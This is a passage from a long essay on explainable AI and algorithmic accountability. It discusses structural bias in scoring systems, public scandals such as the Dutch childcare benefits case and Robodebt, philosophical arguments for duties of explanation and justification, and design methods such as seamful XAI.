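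Lopez finds three kinds of bias in the system. It used pre-pandemic data to predict a labour market that the pandemic had changed, which is a technical bias. It recorded everyone as male or female although Austrian law recognised other genders, which she calls a socio-technical bias because the data misrepresented people as a result of an inequality. Women's lower predicted chances are a societal bias. The prediction was roughly correct, because employers discriminated against women.

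RR-XAI turns the last two categories into a diagnosis. A person who receives an explanation first asks whether the decision relied on an identity category, such as gender, or on a proxy for one. If it did, they then ask whether this misrepresents reality because of a structural inequality. If so, the system has produced the bias, and the remedy is recognition, which means the company must acknowledge the discrimination and correct the system. The person may also have a legal claim. If the system has accurately represented an unjust reality, the remedy is redistribution. Fahimi and colleagues illustrate the two diagnoses with invented letters.

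| | Rejected job applicant | Refused borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | Under three years' experience in technology; attended an all-female college; no experience with Java | Oldest current account opened ten years ago; four credit cards; no property loan |
| Connection with gender | The college reveals it | Past discrimination has left men and women with unequal property |
| Diagnosis | The system learned from CVs that came mostly from men | The system reflects an existing inequality |
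| Remedy | Balance the training data; bring a discrimination claim | Change how society distributes property |

The hiring letter resembles the case of a recruiting tool that Amazon withdrew because it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". In the EU, such a letter could help the applicant establish a presumption of discrimination, and the company would then have to prove its system was lawful. The loan letter is harder to use because it doesn't mention gender, so only someone who already knew about unequal property ownership would see a connection. Fahimi and colleagues also consider the bank's use of property loans lawful, because such loans are a good sign of financial reliability.

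The framework's weakness is that "reality" means something different in each case. In the hiring case it means what the law requires, that gender should not affect who gets a job. In the loan case it means how property is actually distributed. Swapping the standards would reverse the diagnoses, because the hiring tool would then accurately reflect an industry that mostly employs men, and the credit model would depart from a fair distribution of property. Fahimi and colleagues admit that the hiring case could fit either diagnosis, and Lopez describes the boundary between her categories as blurry and partly a matter of values.

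Lopez classes the hospital algorithm as repairable because costs misrepresented illness, while Smart and Kasirzadeh treat it as a product of structural racism. Both classifications fit, because unequal access to care made costs a bad measure of need, and a better measure would correct the algorithm without improving anyone's access.

The test that Obermeyer and colleagues used could make the diagnosis less arbitrary. An employer could check whether graduates of all-female colleges perform better at work than other people with the same score. If they do, the score is wrong and the employer can correct it. If a lender finds that borrowers without property loans default as often as their scores predict, the score is accurate and the injustice has another source. Somebody would still have to choose what to measure, and a biased manager's performance ratings would make the test unreliable.

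### Stamboliev and the Dutch benefits scandal

Stamboliev (2023), in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, argues that the problem begins earlier, with the decision to focus on explaining the algorithm. In Stamboliev's view, XAI depoliticises transparency by presenting it as a neutral technical solution to opaque systems, although people with interests decide what to reveal. This framing implies that a discriminatory algorithm is merely broken and can be fixed without changing how an institution uses it. Focusing on the algorithm also distracts from other things that remain hidden. Most explanations suit experts, so the people a system harms still cannot act on them.

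The main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm to flag people who might be committing benefits fraud. It treated foreign and dual nationals as higher risks. Officials wrongly demanded repayments from thousands of carers, many of whom had no way to contest them. The demands drove families into poverty, and some people lost custody of their children or killed themselves. The government eventually resigned.

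The algorithm was only part of what went wrong. Officials could not check its results, but they also interpreted the law strictly, and the government had promised rewards for uncovering fraud. Tax secrecy rules made the system harder to examine. Stamboliev accepts that explanations might have helped officials intervene sooner, but speculates that they would have changed little for the families, who had no power to stop the system.

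This probably underestimates what a good explanation could have done. If the authorities had told a parent that a second nationality had raised the estimated risk of fraud, the parent would have had evidence of discrimination, much like the applicant from the all-female college. Still, the families needed to know about the rewards and why officials were so harsh in demanding repayment, and a faithful account of the model would have covered neither.

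The broader charge against XAI rests on a reading of selected texts, and Stamboliev acknowledges that some researchers in the field are critical of it. RR-XAI, which appeared two years later and has a computer scientist among its authors, is a clear exception. Stamboliev would keep XAI and give citizens a part in deciding which systems governments use and what they must explain.

### Who can use a structural explanation

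Someone who needs a loan this week gains little from learning about the history of property ownership, whereas the applicant who was three points short of the bank's threshold could at least look for a better-paid job. Fahimi and colleagues concede that one person seldom has the money and time for a lawsuit, and that nobody can redistribute property alone. They suggest that people pass their explanations on to civil society organisations, some of which already collect cases of algorithmic discrimination. The University of Ottawa's *Rethinking algorithmic bias* likewise proposes that policymakers treat biased outputs as evidence of wider disparities, using predictive policing in Chicago as its example.

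Advice about individual changes can also make people feel responsible for a problem they did not cause, and it can't help everyone when the number of loans is fixed. So both kinds of explanation are useful, but not necessarily to the same people. Most structural explanations don't belong in a refusal letter, but they could be very useful to a regulator or borrowers' group that has thousands of letters. The tenant is an exception, because landlords in the area routinely end leases, which is a good reason to ask the bank to disregard the moves.

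### Whether anyone can check it

Structural explanations can be too vague to test. In their hiring example, Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute the model's bias to "decades of systemic exclusion" that reinforce a belief that leadership suits men, but it is difficult to say what evidence would count against this explanation.

Narrower claims are easier to check. If unequal pay explains why Lisa gives up work, men should usually be the ones to leave work in couples where the woman earns more, whereas if women's preferences explain it, women should still leave more often in those couples. The philosopher Lauren Ross argues that social structures explain outcomes by acting as causal constraints, which implies that changing a structure should change what people do. A researcher could therefore compare cities that restrict landlords' power to end leases with cities that do not. If tenants moved equally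 often in both, this power would be a less likely explanation for the moves.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Obermeyer and his co-authors could identify the cause of the bias because they had the hospital algorithm's inputs, its outputs and the patients' later health. They note that most large-scale algorithms are proprietary, so outside researchers can usually only guess at the cause of a disparity. A company that objects that structural explanations are unproven may be withholding the data needed to test them.

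### Whether it excuses the bank

A bank might welcome a structural explanation, because if society is to blame for how property is distributed, the bank can present its refusals as mere measurement.

Young explains why this excuse is attractive. People usually assign responsibility by looking for the person whose action caused the harm, which she calls the liability model. Nobody can trace Sandy's homelessness to one developer, landlord or buyer, so people tend to treat it as a misfortune. Young proposes a further kind of responsibility, political responsibility, for those who take part in the processes that produce an injustice. How much each should do depends partly on their power and how they benefit. On this view, a large bank bears more responsibility than a single homeowner, even if neither is guilty of anything.

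The bank is also liable in the ordinary sense for its own choices. Haslanger borrows the philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between the cause that triggers an event and the cause that gives it its form. If Clyde stands up when the Queen enters a room, her arrival is the trigger, and the rules of etiquette explain why he stands instead of clapping. Both causes are part of the explanation. Similarly, the housing market explains why the tenant had two moves on record, and the bank's rule explains why they led to a refusal. The bank can therefore be blamed for counting the moves even if landlords are to blame for causing them.

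Under RR-XAI, a company that makes the diagnosis itself could still avoid responsibility by calling a bias societal and leaving politicians to act on it. It would be safer for a regulator or court to make the diagnosis, especially since the same case can often fit either category. Fahimi and colleagues add that a societal diagnosis may be a reason not to use a system at all.

Users must also choose how to respond to an accurate prediction. The Austrian employment service could have given women more help because of their lower chances of finding work, but its design would have moved some of them into the group that got less help. Similarly, a bank can stop counting moves caused by landlords ending leases, even though it cannot stop landlords from ending them.

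## From explanation to justification: what those with power owe

A faithful explanation can show a tenant how the bank counts house moves, and a structural one can show why tenants move so often, but neither requires anyone at the bank to defend the rule. Several philosophers argue that people who exercise power through AI owe a defence of what they do, but they disagree about who is entitled to it and what would make it good enough.

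### Lazar: explanations owed to the public

The most systematic argument comes from the philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. It has four steps:

1. People use AI to gain new power over others and to intensify power they already have, including the power to govern.
2. However good its results, such power must be legitimate, and those who hold it must have authority.
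3. Legitimacy and authority both require publicity.
4. So people who govern through AI must be able to explain their decisions to the political community.

Lazar defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. His example is COMPAS, a secret commercial algorithm used in the United States to help decide whom to detain before trial. The head of the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, anyone who wanted that much influence had to go through legislatures or courts.

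The second step rests on the democratic values of individual liberty, equality between people, and a community's control over its own affairs. Power over others threatens all three, so Lazar asks what it is used for, how it is used and who holds it. Good results address only the first question, so even a wise and kind dictator would fail on the other two. Legitimacy concerns how power is used, and requires known rules, consistent treatment, and ways to challenge decisions and remove the people in charge. Authority concerns who holds power, and those who govern get it through democratic authorisation.

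For the third step, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and tells only them, and nobody keeps a record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, neither can establish that the order carries authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority, because authority partly consists in people being able to recognise it.

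The fourth step requires that a reasonably competent citizen be able to find out which rules and data the system used, whether it treated similar cases alike, whether a trivial change would have reversed the result, and who made and authorised the choices behind it. Lazar does not require an explanation of every decision or of a model's inner workings.

The Australian "Robodebt" scheme shows how useful such information can be. It compared people's welfare payments with an average of their annual income. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in half a year and claimed benefits while earning nothing in the other half. Averaging would assign them A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, and make it look as if they had concealed A$13,000. Anyone can see the mistake without reading the code. Vredenburgh notes in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that once campaigners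 had publicised the method, people could correct false debts without an explanation of their own case.

The step from publicity to explanation is the easiest to dispute, because citizens might instead rely on an auditor they trust. Lazar accepts something similar in medicine, where patients can reasonably take a drug that nobody fully understands. But trials have tested the drug, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. Those conditions often don't hold elsewhere. When a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An auditor could check some things for the public, but would need an explanation to do so.

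The argument also applies only to people who govern, meaning those who settle, implement and enforce an institution's norms. One small bank among twenty hardly governs the people it turns away. A credit agency such as SCHUFA, whose scores many lenders rely on, comes much closer to governing. Customers' consent would not exempt it from the argument, since Lazar thinks consent counts only when people have a reasonable alternative.

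### Vredenburgh: explanations owed to the individual

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, begins with the person affected by a decision. In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, the authorities arrest and eventually execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. Vredenburgh compares him to schoolteachers in Washington, D.C., which introduced a proprietary model in 2009 to identify poor performers. Some teachers lost their jobs and could find nobody to explain why.

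Josef K. and the teachers lacked what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence the rules, plan one's life around them and challenge mistakes or unfairness in how others apply them. People need this ability most in hierarchical institutions they cannot realistically avoid.

Vredenburgh argues that an interest creates a right only if the interest is weighty, widespread and under threat, the right is necessary to protect it, and the burden of the right is tolerable. The necessity condition explains why she thinks people need an explanation and not just evidence of wrongdoing. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination based on the disorder and filed a complaint.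 Most people with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it, because they would not have known why employers thought the test mattered.

Vredenburgh therefore asks institutions for both a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it, and a causal explanation, which adds what generally brings about the outcome the institution wants, such as repayment of a loan. The bank would have to tell the tenant that it counts moves because it believes frequent movers default more often. This would give the tenant a claim to rebut, and it is more than European or American law clearly requires.

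The third condition, cost, is harder to meet. A short account of a complicated system may be too crude to use, and a personalised one may be too expensive to produce. Vredenburgh would have institutions describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts to help people use the information. Welfare caseworkers already do this, and they can notice patterns across many cases that a single applicant cannot. The proposal would cost a good deal more than a better letter, but it fits Karusala and colleagues' finding that people mostly succeed in challenging decisions when someone helps them.

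Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to an explanation. According to MINT Research, they argue in a 2025 paper that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh partly agrees, conceding that an explanation is useless to someone who has no way to appeal, and that it can be better to make any one decision matter less. For example, if a government required banks to use several credit-scoring models, people would have less need for a personal explanation from each.

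Lazar's and Vredenburgh's accounts are compatible, and each covers cases the other misses. Vredenburgh's right can apply to an ordinary lender that does not govern anyone. Lazar's duty remains even if everyone subject to the decisions is satisfied, because the rest of the community still has a stake in who exercises power over its members.

### Reasons nobody could reject, or reasons to argue over

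In a 2018 paper, *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, the computer scientist Reuben Binns drew on Rawls and Habermas to propose a standard for judging the reasons an institution gives. As Pamuk summarises it, an algorithmic system must be justified by values that nobody could reasonably reject.

This standard is most attractive to people who are likely to lose a vote, because it requires a reason that members of a minority could accept too, even though the majority may be happy with a system that burdens them. It also does not depend on who can organise a protest or hire a lawyer. People who are refused loans, and who seldom meet each other, have as strong a claim as students who can hold a large protest.

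Pamuk objects that this approach describes what idealised citizens would accept and leaves real ones with little to do except receive justifications. She prefers to treat justification as a political practice in which officials defend their choices in public, others question them, and voters or legislators can impose sanctions. The reasons officials give may be partisan, and some citizens will reject them.

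The best case for Pamuk's view is that shared values often do not settle the choice. Suppose 100 children in a county, each from a different family, are in danger at home. If the county's screening tool used a low threshold, it would lead to 1,000 investigations and find 90 of these children. A higher threshold would lead to 400 investigations and find 70. The low threshold would protect 20 more children but send investigators to 580 more families who have done nothing wrong. Nobody could reasonably reject protecting children or leaving innocent families alone, but these values do not determine the threshold. If experts chose it and declared that all reasonable people must agree, they would be hiding a political decision.

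But the values do exclude some reasons. The county could not justify avoiding investigations in rich neighbourhoods by saying that rich parents complain more effectively. Binns's standard is therefore better at ruling out justifications, and Pamuk's process is better at choosing among those that remain.

Pamuk borrows a related distinction between forensic and agent-centred accountability from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Forensic accountability means judging conduct against existing norms, as a court does. In agent-centred accountability, an agent answers to the people on whose behalf they act, and those people can decide what standards to apply. Pamuk considers agent-centred accountability appropriate for AI systems that create new winners and losers, much as a new budget does, and criticises Lazar for relying on forensic accountability.

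That criticism is only partly fair. Lazar does list fixed procedural standards, but he also says that whether reasons are on the public record, where people can object to them, probably matters more than whether they are beyond reasonable rejection. This is close to Pamuk's view.

### Pamuk's system-level justification

Pamuk distinguishes five things that an institution could justify. The questions in the table apply them to the bank.

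| What needs justifying | What someone could ask the bank |
|---|---|
| The decision in one case | Why did two moves lead to this refusal? |
| The decision rule or algorithm | Why do moves count at all, and why this much? |
| The choice of what to optimise | Why predict defaults, and not whether a loan would help the borrower? |
| How, and how well, the developers trained the algorithm | Which past borrowers did it learn from, and how often is it wrong? |
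| The effects on society | Do tenants now get less credit than homeowners? |

Counterfactuals and disclosures about the model mainly address the first two. Pamuk concentrates on the last three and calls a public defence of them a system-level justification. This justification covers the data, algorithm, decision rule, staff and results together. The people in charge have to provide it, because no explanation tool can supply their purposes.

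Her reason is that some models are nonintuitive, in Selbst and Barocas's sense, even to their designers. If a child-protection tool raises a family's score because of the parents' shopping habits, officials may have no good explanation for why shopping matters. Some legal scholars conclude that governments need not make such connections intuitive. Pamuk agrees that officials may be unable to do so, but thinks they can still explain what the system is for, which mistakes they have chosen to risk and who bears the burden.

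A drawback of this solution is that a bank could give an impressive defence of its overall aims without mentioning moves, even though the tenant's complaint is about the rule, the second item on the list. A review of the system's effects might reveal that tenants were losing out, but only if somebody compared them with homeowners. Vredenburgh's normative explanation would address the rule directly. An institution that owed both this explanation and a defence of the whole system could not use the defence to avoid questions about the rule.

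Pamuk also writes about governments, which can answer for their systems in legislatures, public hearings and elections. A private bank answers to its shareholders, and would owe the public a similar defence only if a regulator or legislature demanded one.

### Three public systems

The British algorithm that graded school-leavers in 2020 is the most favourable case. It used each school's past results and the school's ranking of its students. In a simplified version, if 10% of a school's chemistry students had earned an A in earlier years, a class of 20 would get two As. The student ranked third could not get an A, however good they were. Pamuk uses this system, although it was not machine learning, because it clearly separates the kinds of explanation.

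A counterfactual explanation would have been that the student needed a higher rank, but achieving it would only have pushed someone else down. A list of variables and weights would have shown that the school mattered, but not whether this was a mistake. The government justified the system by saying it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. People could then connect that aim with the harm to good students at large state schools, and they knew whom to blame. They condemned the system on political rather than legal grounds, as one more advantage for private schools.

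Pamuk credits the justification with making the protests effective, but students could already see that their grades were lower than expected, and many would probably have protested anyway. The explanation more clearly contributed by directing their anger at particular choices and officials.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is a test case for whether openness is enough. Staff who take calls about possible child abuse combine its score with their own judgment when deciding whether to send an investigator. The score draws on records that include homelessness, jail, disability and mental health treatment. The county was open about the tool, but the dispute about bias stayed among academics. The tool's designers promoted it as more accurate and fairer, aims that hardly anyone would oppose. Pamuk wants county officials to explain, in a forum that the affected families can reach, which trade-offs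 they made and how screening has changed for different groups.

A public hearing could settle which kind of bias the county was trying to avoid. Researchers can measure whether the tool treats two groups equally only after somebody has decided what equal treatment means. The academics' dispute would remain, since a hearing cannot establish whether the predictions are biased.

By contrast, US officials disclosed very little about the "Catch and Revoke" policy, under which an AI tool searches foreign students' posts for support for terrorism. Pamuk cites reports of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The government first justified them by citing a 1952 immigration law, and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. Disclosing the model might reveal that verses from the Quran raised a student's score, but not whether the developers had a defensible reason for this.

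Pamuk would instead ask how the developers defined "terrorist" and "pro-Hamas", what examples they used and whether they treated all terrorist groups alike. She would also ask how many innocent students the government was prepared to expel to avoid missing one sympathiser. People can understand these questions without technical training. But officials could refuse to answer, and Pamuk acknowledges that her proposal depends on a critical public and on effective ways to punish officials.

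### The case for judging outcomes

Some sceptics think the search for explanations is a mistake. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) accepts that explanations could promote fairness, autonomy and protection from social harm, but doubts whether anyone can provide the right ones.

Suppose a lender refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The applicant may also need to know why that factor made a difference. A loan history might show that someone borrows responsibly, or it might merely indicate wealth, which would be a less fair basis for the decision. Taylor raises three problems with a right to this information. In complex systems, people may be unable to identify the factors that made a difference. Even if they can, an automated system may have no reasons for relying on them. And the right would subject companies to far more scrutiny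 than bank managers faced, so the case for it would have to be very strong.

Taylor recommends evaluating what automated decisions do instead of asking why. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify acting against it.

*Against Interpretability*, a 2020 paper by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, reaches a similar conclusion with different arguments. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sets out Krishnan's replies to three arguments for explanation. Krishnan replies that a system's reliability already gives decision makers grounds to believe its output, and that regulators can detect discrimination by comparing results across groups. Staff who need to combine the output with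 their own judgment, on this view, need only know which features the system considered.

The reply about discrimination is strong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' health. An explanation is a poor substitute for such a comparison, since several experiments have shown that explanations can hide discrimination.

Buijsman disputes the reply about reliability on its own terms, arguing that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions. In one study, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI system that was 86% accurate. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people working alone, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those using an 85% accurate AI system did worse than those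 using a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

Explanations might not have helped, however. Buijsman admits that in most experiments, feature scores and counterfactuals barely improved people's decisions. He blames the methods, because participants also became no better at predicting the model's outputs, which suggests they had not understood it. Explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have done better. These findings support explanation in principle but give little support to the tools that banks can buy today.

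Buijsman instead proposes keeping opaque AI away from decisions that need explaining. He describes an insurer whose system automatically pays claims with high scores and passes the rest to employees, who judge them without AI help. Every rejection is then made by a person who can explain it. A bank could do the same with loans, but its employees would know that any application they received had not been approved automatically, which might influence them. The German loan consultants also show that a human decision maker may still give invented reasons.

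Outcomes cannot replace justification. Suppose an audit finds that a bank rejects 30% of tenants' applications and 15% of homeowners'. Somebody still has to decide whether the difference is acceptable, which requires hearing the bank's reasons and the tenants' objections. Population figures also don't help an applicant whose record contains a mistake. Taylor acknowledges that she has not worked out how a focus on outcomes would protect fairness or autonomy.

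Taylor's point about secrecy can also support demanding reasons from companies. She thinks people may treat a secretive company as a source of outcomes and not of reasons, much as they would not blame a tree for dropping a branch on a car. But a company chooses to be secretive, and a legislature can make it stop. Taylor agrees that people could reasonably demand reasons from a company that became more open. If they stopped asking because a company was secretive, they would reward it for hiding its reasons.

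### A model has no reasons of its own

Graff offers a deeper version of Taylor's second problem. People often say that explanation tools reveal a model's reasons. The philosopher John Zerilli defends this way of speaking, drawing on Daniel Dennett's account of how people make sense of behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. People usually give the reasons for official decisions in those same terms.

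Graff considers two kinds of theory about what an agent's reasons are. On the first, reasons are internal states that cause or dispose the agent to act, and they involve taking something to count in favour of the action. It is unclear how anything inside a black-box model could amount to such an attitude. On the second, giving someone's reasons means interpreting their decision so that it makes sense from their point of view, which requires recognisable beliefs and concerns. Graff argues that black-box models do not meet this condition. A tool that reports that a long repayment term raised the risk score identifies a cause. Calling that cause the model's reason creates false expectations and may lead people to rely on the model too much.

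Like Esposito, several researchers object to asking more of AI than of people, whose decisions are opaque too. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues in reply that people who give a reason often hold themselves to it later. A loan officer who tells one applicant that missed payments matter is under some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way, whereas an explanation tool puts no such pressure on the model it describes.

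If Graff is right, that undermines the idea that a better tool could turn an explanation into a justification. It hardly affects the arguments of Lazar, Vredenburgh and Pamuk, because the reasons they ask for are people's reasons. Someone at the bank decided to predict defaults, chose the data and approved the result. The bank cannot answer the tenant by offering an explanation of the model in place of the reasons for those decisions.

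### When the public accepts an unjust system

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" differently from Lazar. For Abiri, power is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that its holders exercise it rightfully. People may not believe this even when a system works well, as social media companies discovered when users began to question their right to make rules for public debate. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews content decisions, may make the company's procedures fairer, but it cannot explain why Meta should have such power.

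Abiri recommends three principles. Bodies that the public already recognises, such as legislatures and regulators, should adopt the important rules. Institutions should publish the rules in plain language, with a record of changes. People should be able to have a decision reviewed impartially.

However, it is easier to make the public believe an institution is legitimate than to make it just. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that respondents in China saw policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when they had a legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect than legal form. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which institutions publish rules that do not constrain them and hold consultations that change nothing.

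A public may accept a system because its paperwork looks respectable. This is a problem for Pamuk, who lets the political process determine whether a justification is accepted as legitimate. "Catch and Revoke" is a hard test of this view because American voters could hear a complete justification of the policy and approve of it, while the foreign students it affects cannot vote. The students could protest, but the government is searching their posts for reasons to remove them. Pamuk keeps a role for courts in protecting rights, but this helps only where the law already recognises the right. On Lazar's account, the students are owed an explanation because the policy restricts their freedom, but they are not part of the public that authorises it. Binns's standard serves them best because it depends on whether they could reasonably reject the policy, no matter who supports it.

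The same difficulty can arise without any deception or censorship. In a country where 70% of voters own their homes, a public bank might openly defend its rule about house moves by explaining that it reduces losses and keeps interest rates slightly lower for everyone else, and most voters might approve. Whether tenants can reasonably reject the rule depends partly on whether people whose landlords ended their leases default more often. If they don't, a majority vote cannot make the rule fair to tenants, but if they do, reasonable people may disagree about who should bear the cost, and a vote is a more legitimate way to settle the matter.

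Critics who overrule the public in the first case need to be careful, since they may be wrong about the facts and nobody elected them. They can avoid claiming special authority by publishing the default figures and demanding that the bank defend its rule again. This works only if the bank keeps records of why people moved and the tenants have a forum that can reopen a decision most voters consider closed.

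## Designing explanations with power in view

Tenants who want a decision reopened need to know enough to argue their case, and what they know depends largely on who designs the explanations. Several researchers have turned the critics' concerns into procedures that designers can follow.

### Who, what and how

Dhar and colleagues divide the design of an explanation into three questions: who needs it, what it must explain and how to deliver it. After answering each one, the designer considers the ethical consequences, such as whether the choice leaves some people knowing less than others or makes the organisation harder to hold to account.

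An explanation may be for developers, operators who use the output (such as doctors and bankers), validators who check the system, or the people it affects. Advocacy groups can count as validators, so a tenants' union could ask for the kind of structured explanation an auditor gets. An explanation can cover one decision or the model's general behaviour, and it can take the form of numbers, charts, text or an interactive tool. Some methods need more computing power or more access to the model than others. Dhar and colleagues consider text the most accessible form for the people affected, but warn that polished prose can hide a model's faults.

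The worked example is an imaginary hospital with little money for explanation tools. A model estimates the risk that a patient with chronic heart failure will return to hospital within 30 days. The designers choose the clinician as the audience, SHAP scores for each patient as the content, and a ranked bar chart with a sentence of text as the format. For one patient, the main factors are a recent emergency admission (+0.24), low sodium (+0.18) and high blood pressure (+0.15).

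The ethical checks identify problems at every step. Choosing the clinician as the intended user leaves out the patient and treats a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor as the same user. The scores do not show whether a factor such as previous hospital stays partly reflects poverty. A neat chart can make clinicians overconfident, so the designers should also explain what the model cannot take into account.

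The example has another problem that Dhar and colleagues do not mention. The sentence accompanying the chart attributes the risk to the emergency visit, low sodium and "multiple prior readmissions". Readmissions are not among the chart's main factors, and the sentence omits high blood pressure, which is. A clinician would get two different explanations of one prediction, so designers need to check that explanations are faithful to the model as well as ethical.

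More seriously, the ethical checks do not change the design. The designers notice that the patient gets no explanation but do not provide one. Dhar and colleagues leave much of the remaining work to the hospital, which should document each method's limits, share its evaluations on request, log how staff use the explanations and let clinicians report confusing ones. They do not establish who could make the hospital do this, and patients have no way to report problems. A stricter procedure would require designers to fix each problem, or record who decided not to, before moving on.

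### Showing people where a system may fail

*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) proposes telling users where a system is likely to go wrong. A seam is a mismatch between what designers assumed and what happens in real use. Most software hides its seams to make it easy to use. A map of the weak spots in a home's WiFi shows them, which helps people decide where to sit.

In the main example, a loan officer called Nadia sees that an AI system has refused Ahmed, one of the bank's best customers. Nothing in the list of factors looks wrong. But the developers last updated the system in 2020, when applicants could have only three active loans. New regulations in 2021 raised the limit to five, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia knew about the outdated limit, she could start a manual review. A feature attribution could accurately report that the four loans counted against Ahmed without revealing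 that the limit was out of date.

The design procedure has three steps:

1. Imagine a breakdown, such as staff relying too heavily on the AI.
2. Ask what the team could do to cause that breakdown, at each stage from collecting data to updating the system. Write each seam down as a difference between expectation and reality.
3. Choose which seams to show. Each must help the user act on the AI's advice, contest it or adapt it to their own purposes.

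Ehsan and colleagues tried seamful design with 43 people, mostly AI practitioners and researchers but also five loan officers, in sessions averaging 65 minutes. The participants produced 85 seams and chose to show 47, of which 35 arose after the system went into use. Everyone found at least one seam and could apply the idea to another project, although only one person already knew about seamful design.

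This is good evidence that people can learn the procedure quickly. The study does not show whether it improves decisions, because nobody used the seams to decide on a real loan, and the participants gave their favourable opinions to the people who invented the method. Ehsan and colleagues describe the findings as formative.

The "user" in this study is the loan officer, and no one took part as an applicant. Ahmed, the applicant, benefits only if Nadia, the loan officer, decides to help him. The German loan consultants who hid the software's reasons show that she might not.

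The third step also lets the company choose what to hide. Some concealment is unavoidable, and *PatchLens* (2026) treats it as a design decision. But Ehsan and colleagues allow teams to rank seams by how well they fit business goals, and one participant asked whether the product team or the ethics team would win a disagreement. One obvious seam in the bank's model is that it counts every house move the same way, even though landlords force some tenants out. Applicants would probably want that seam listed, but the bank might prefer to leave it off.

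*Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes a related method, social transparency, which works even when nobody can inspect the model. Users see who acted on earlier recommendations, what they did, when and why. In one example, a salesperson offers a client the price an AI system recommends and loses the sale. The salesperson would have benefited from knowing that more than 65% of colleagues had rejected the system's recommendation. Similarly, a refusal letter could report how often staff overturn similar refusals, which would help applicants who cannot compare their results.

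### Interpretation as a joint product

Both procedures assume that the facts about a system already exist for designers to reveal or hide. Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) reject that assumption in *Emergent, not Immanent*. They draw on the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad's argument that an observer, an instrument and the thing observed take on definite properties only through their relations with one another. On this "Baradian" reading, an explanation is produced jointly by the model, the person, the tool and the setting, rather than found inside the model.

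Morreale and colleagues express this in symbols. Each attempt i to interpret a model M gives a partial result

δᵢ = D(M, Aᵢ, Hᵢ, Cᵢ),

where A is the tool, H the person, C the context and D the process that combines them. The person then compares several results to reach an explanation, and learns something that affects the next attempt. Nobody could calculate anything from this formula, because D has no mathematical definition, but it makes clear that a different person or tool can lead to a different explanation.

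They discuss research that tries to find concepts inside language models as evidence against the usual view. In one case, researchers grouped several internal features under the label "Michael Jordan", although some responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. This shows that people impose labels on models, but not that there was nothing to discover, since anyone who calls the label wrong relies on facts about what the features respond to.

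The paper illustrates its design ideas with an imaginary interface for a system that generates music from text. A developer who wants to know what the system has learned about "sacred" music requests "a string quartet for a sacred ceremony", then changes "sacred" to "religious" or mutes the training tracks from one region. Several people annotate the results, and the interface displays their interpretations side by side without selecting one as correct. They might find that organs and choirs appear only when the training data include music from a particular region.

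The interface also saves earlier attempts so that users can return to them, and it highlights disagreements between analyses. If one analysis labels a string passage as the melody and another labels it as accompaniment, a musician sees both labels and may invent a better category.

Morreale and colleagues have not tested these ideas in use. The example about sacred music is convincing because removing some recordings and hearing the organs disappear is an ordinary experiment, which does not depend on Barad. Other people could repeat it and agree on whether the music contained an organ, even if they disagreed about whether it sounded sacred.

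That distinction matters to someone disputing a refusal. A public agency might welcome, as an excuse, the idea that there is no single correct account of why it turned a person down. Morreale and colleagues do not want to excuse the agency. They hold explainers responsible for what they include and exclude, and they warn that seeing how a system works is little use to people who lack the power to seek a remedy. An agency could safely follow their advice by giving claimants more than one account of a decision, if it checked each one against what the system did.

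They also recommend looking at who funds research on explanations. All three work for Sony AI, and Sony owns a large music catalogue. Another of their imaginary users is a lawyer trying to identify which song in the training data most influenced a new one, a question in which Sony has a stake. This does not refute their argument, but it is the kind of connection they ask readers to notice.

### Giving the people affected a say

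Vatn and Mikalef argue in *Explainable AI (XAI) in a societal citizen perspective* that explanations should also serve people as citizens. They analysed six Norwegian news articles about Meta's 2024 plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram users' personal data unless the users objected. The main themes were shifts in power, conflicting interests and unclear responsibility. The articles show how journalists presented the dispute, which may differ from what citizens wanted to know. Still, Meta had not yet built the system, so the case suggests that people are owed some explanations before an AI system makes any decisions.

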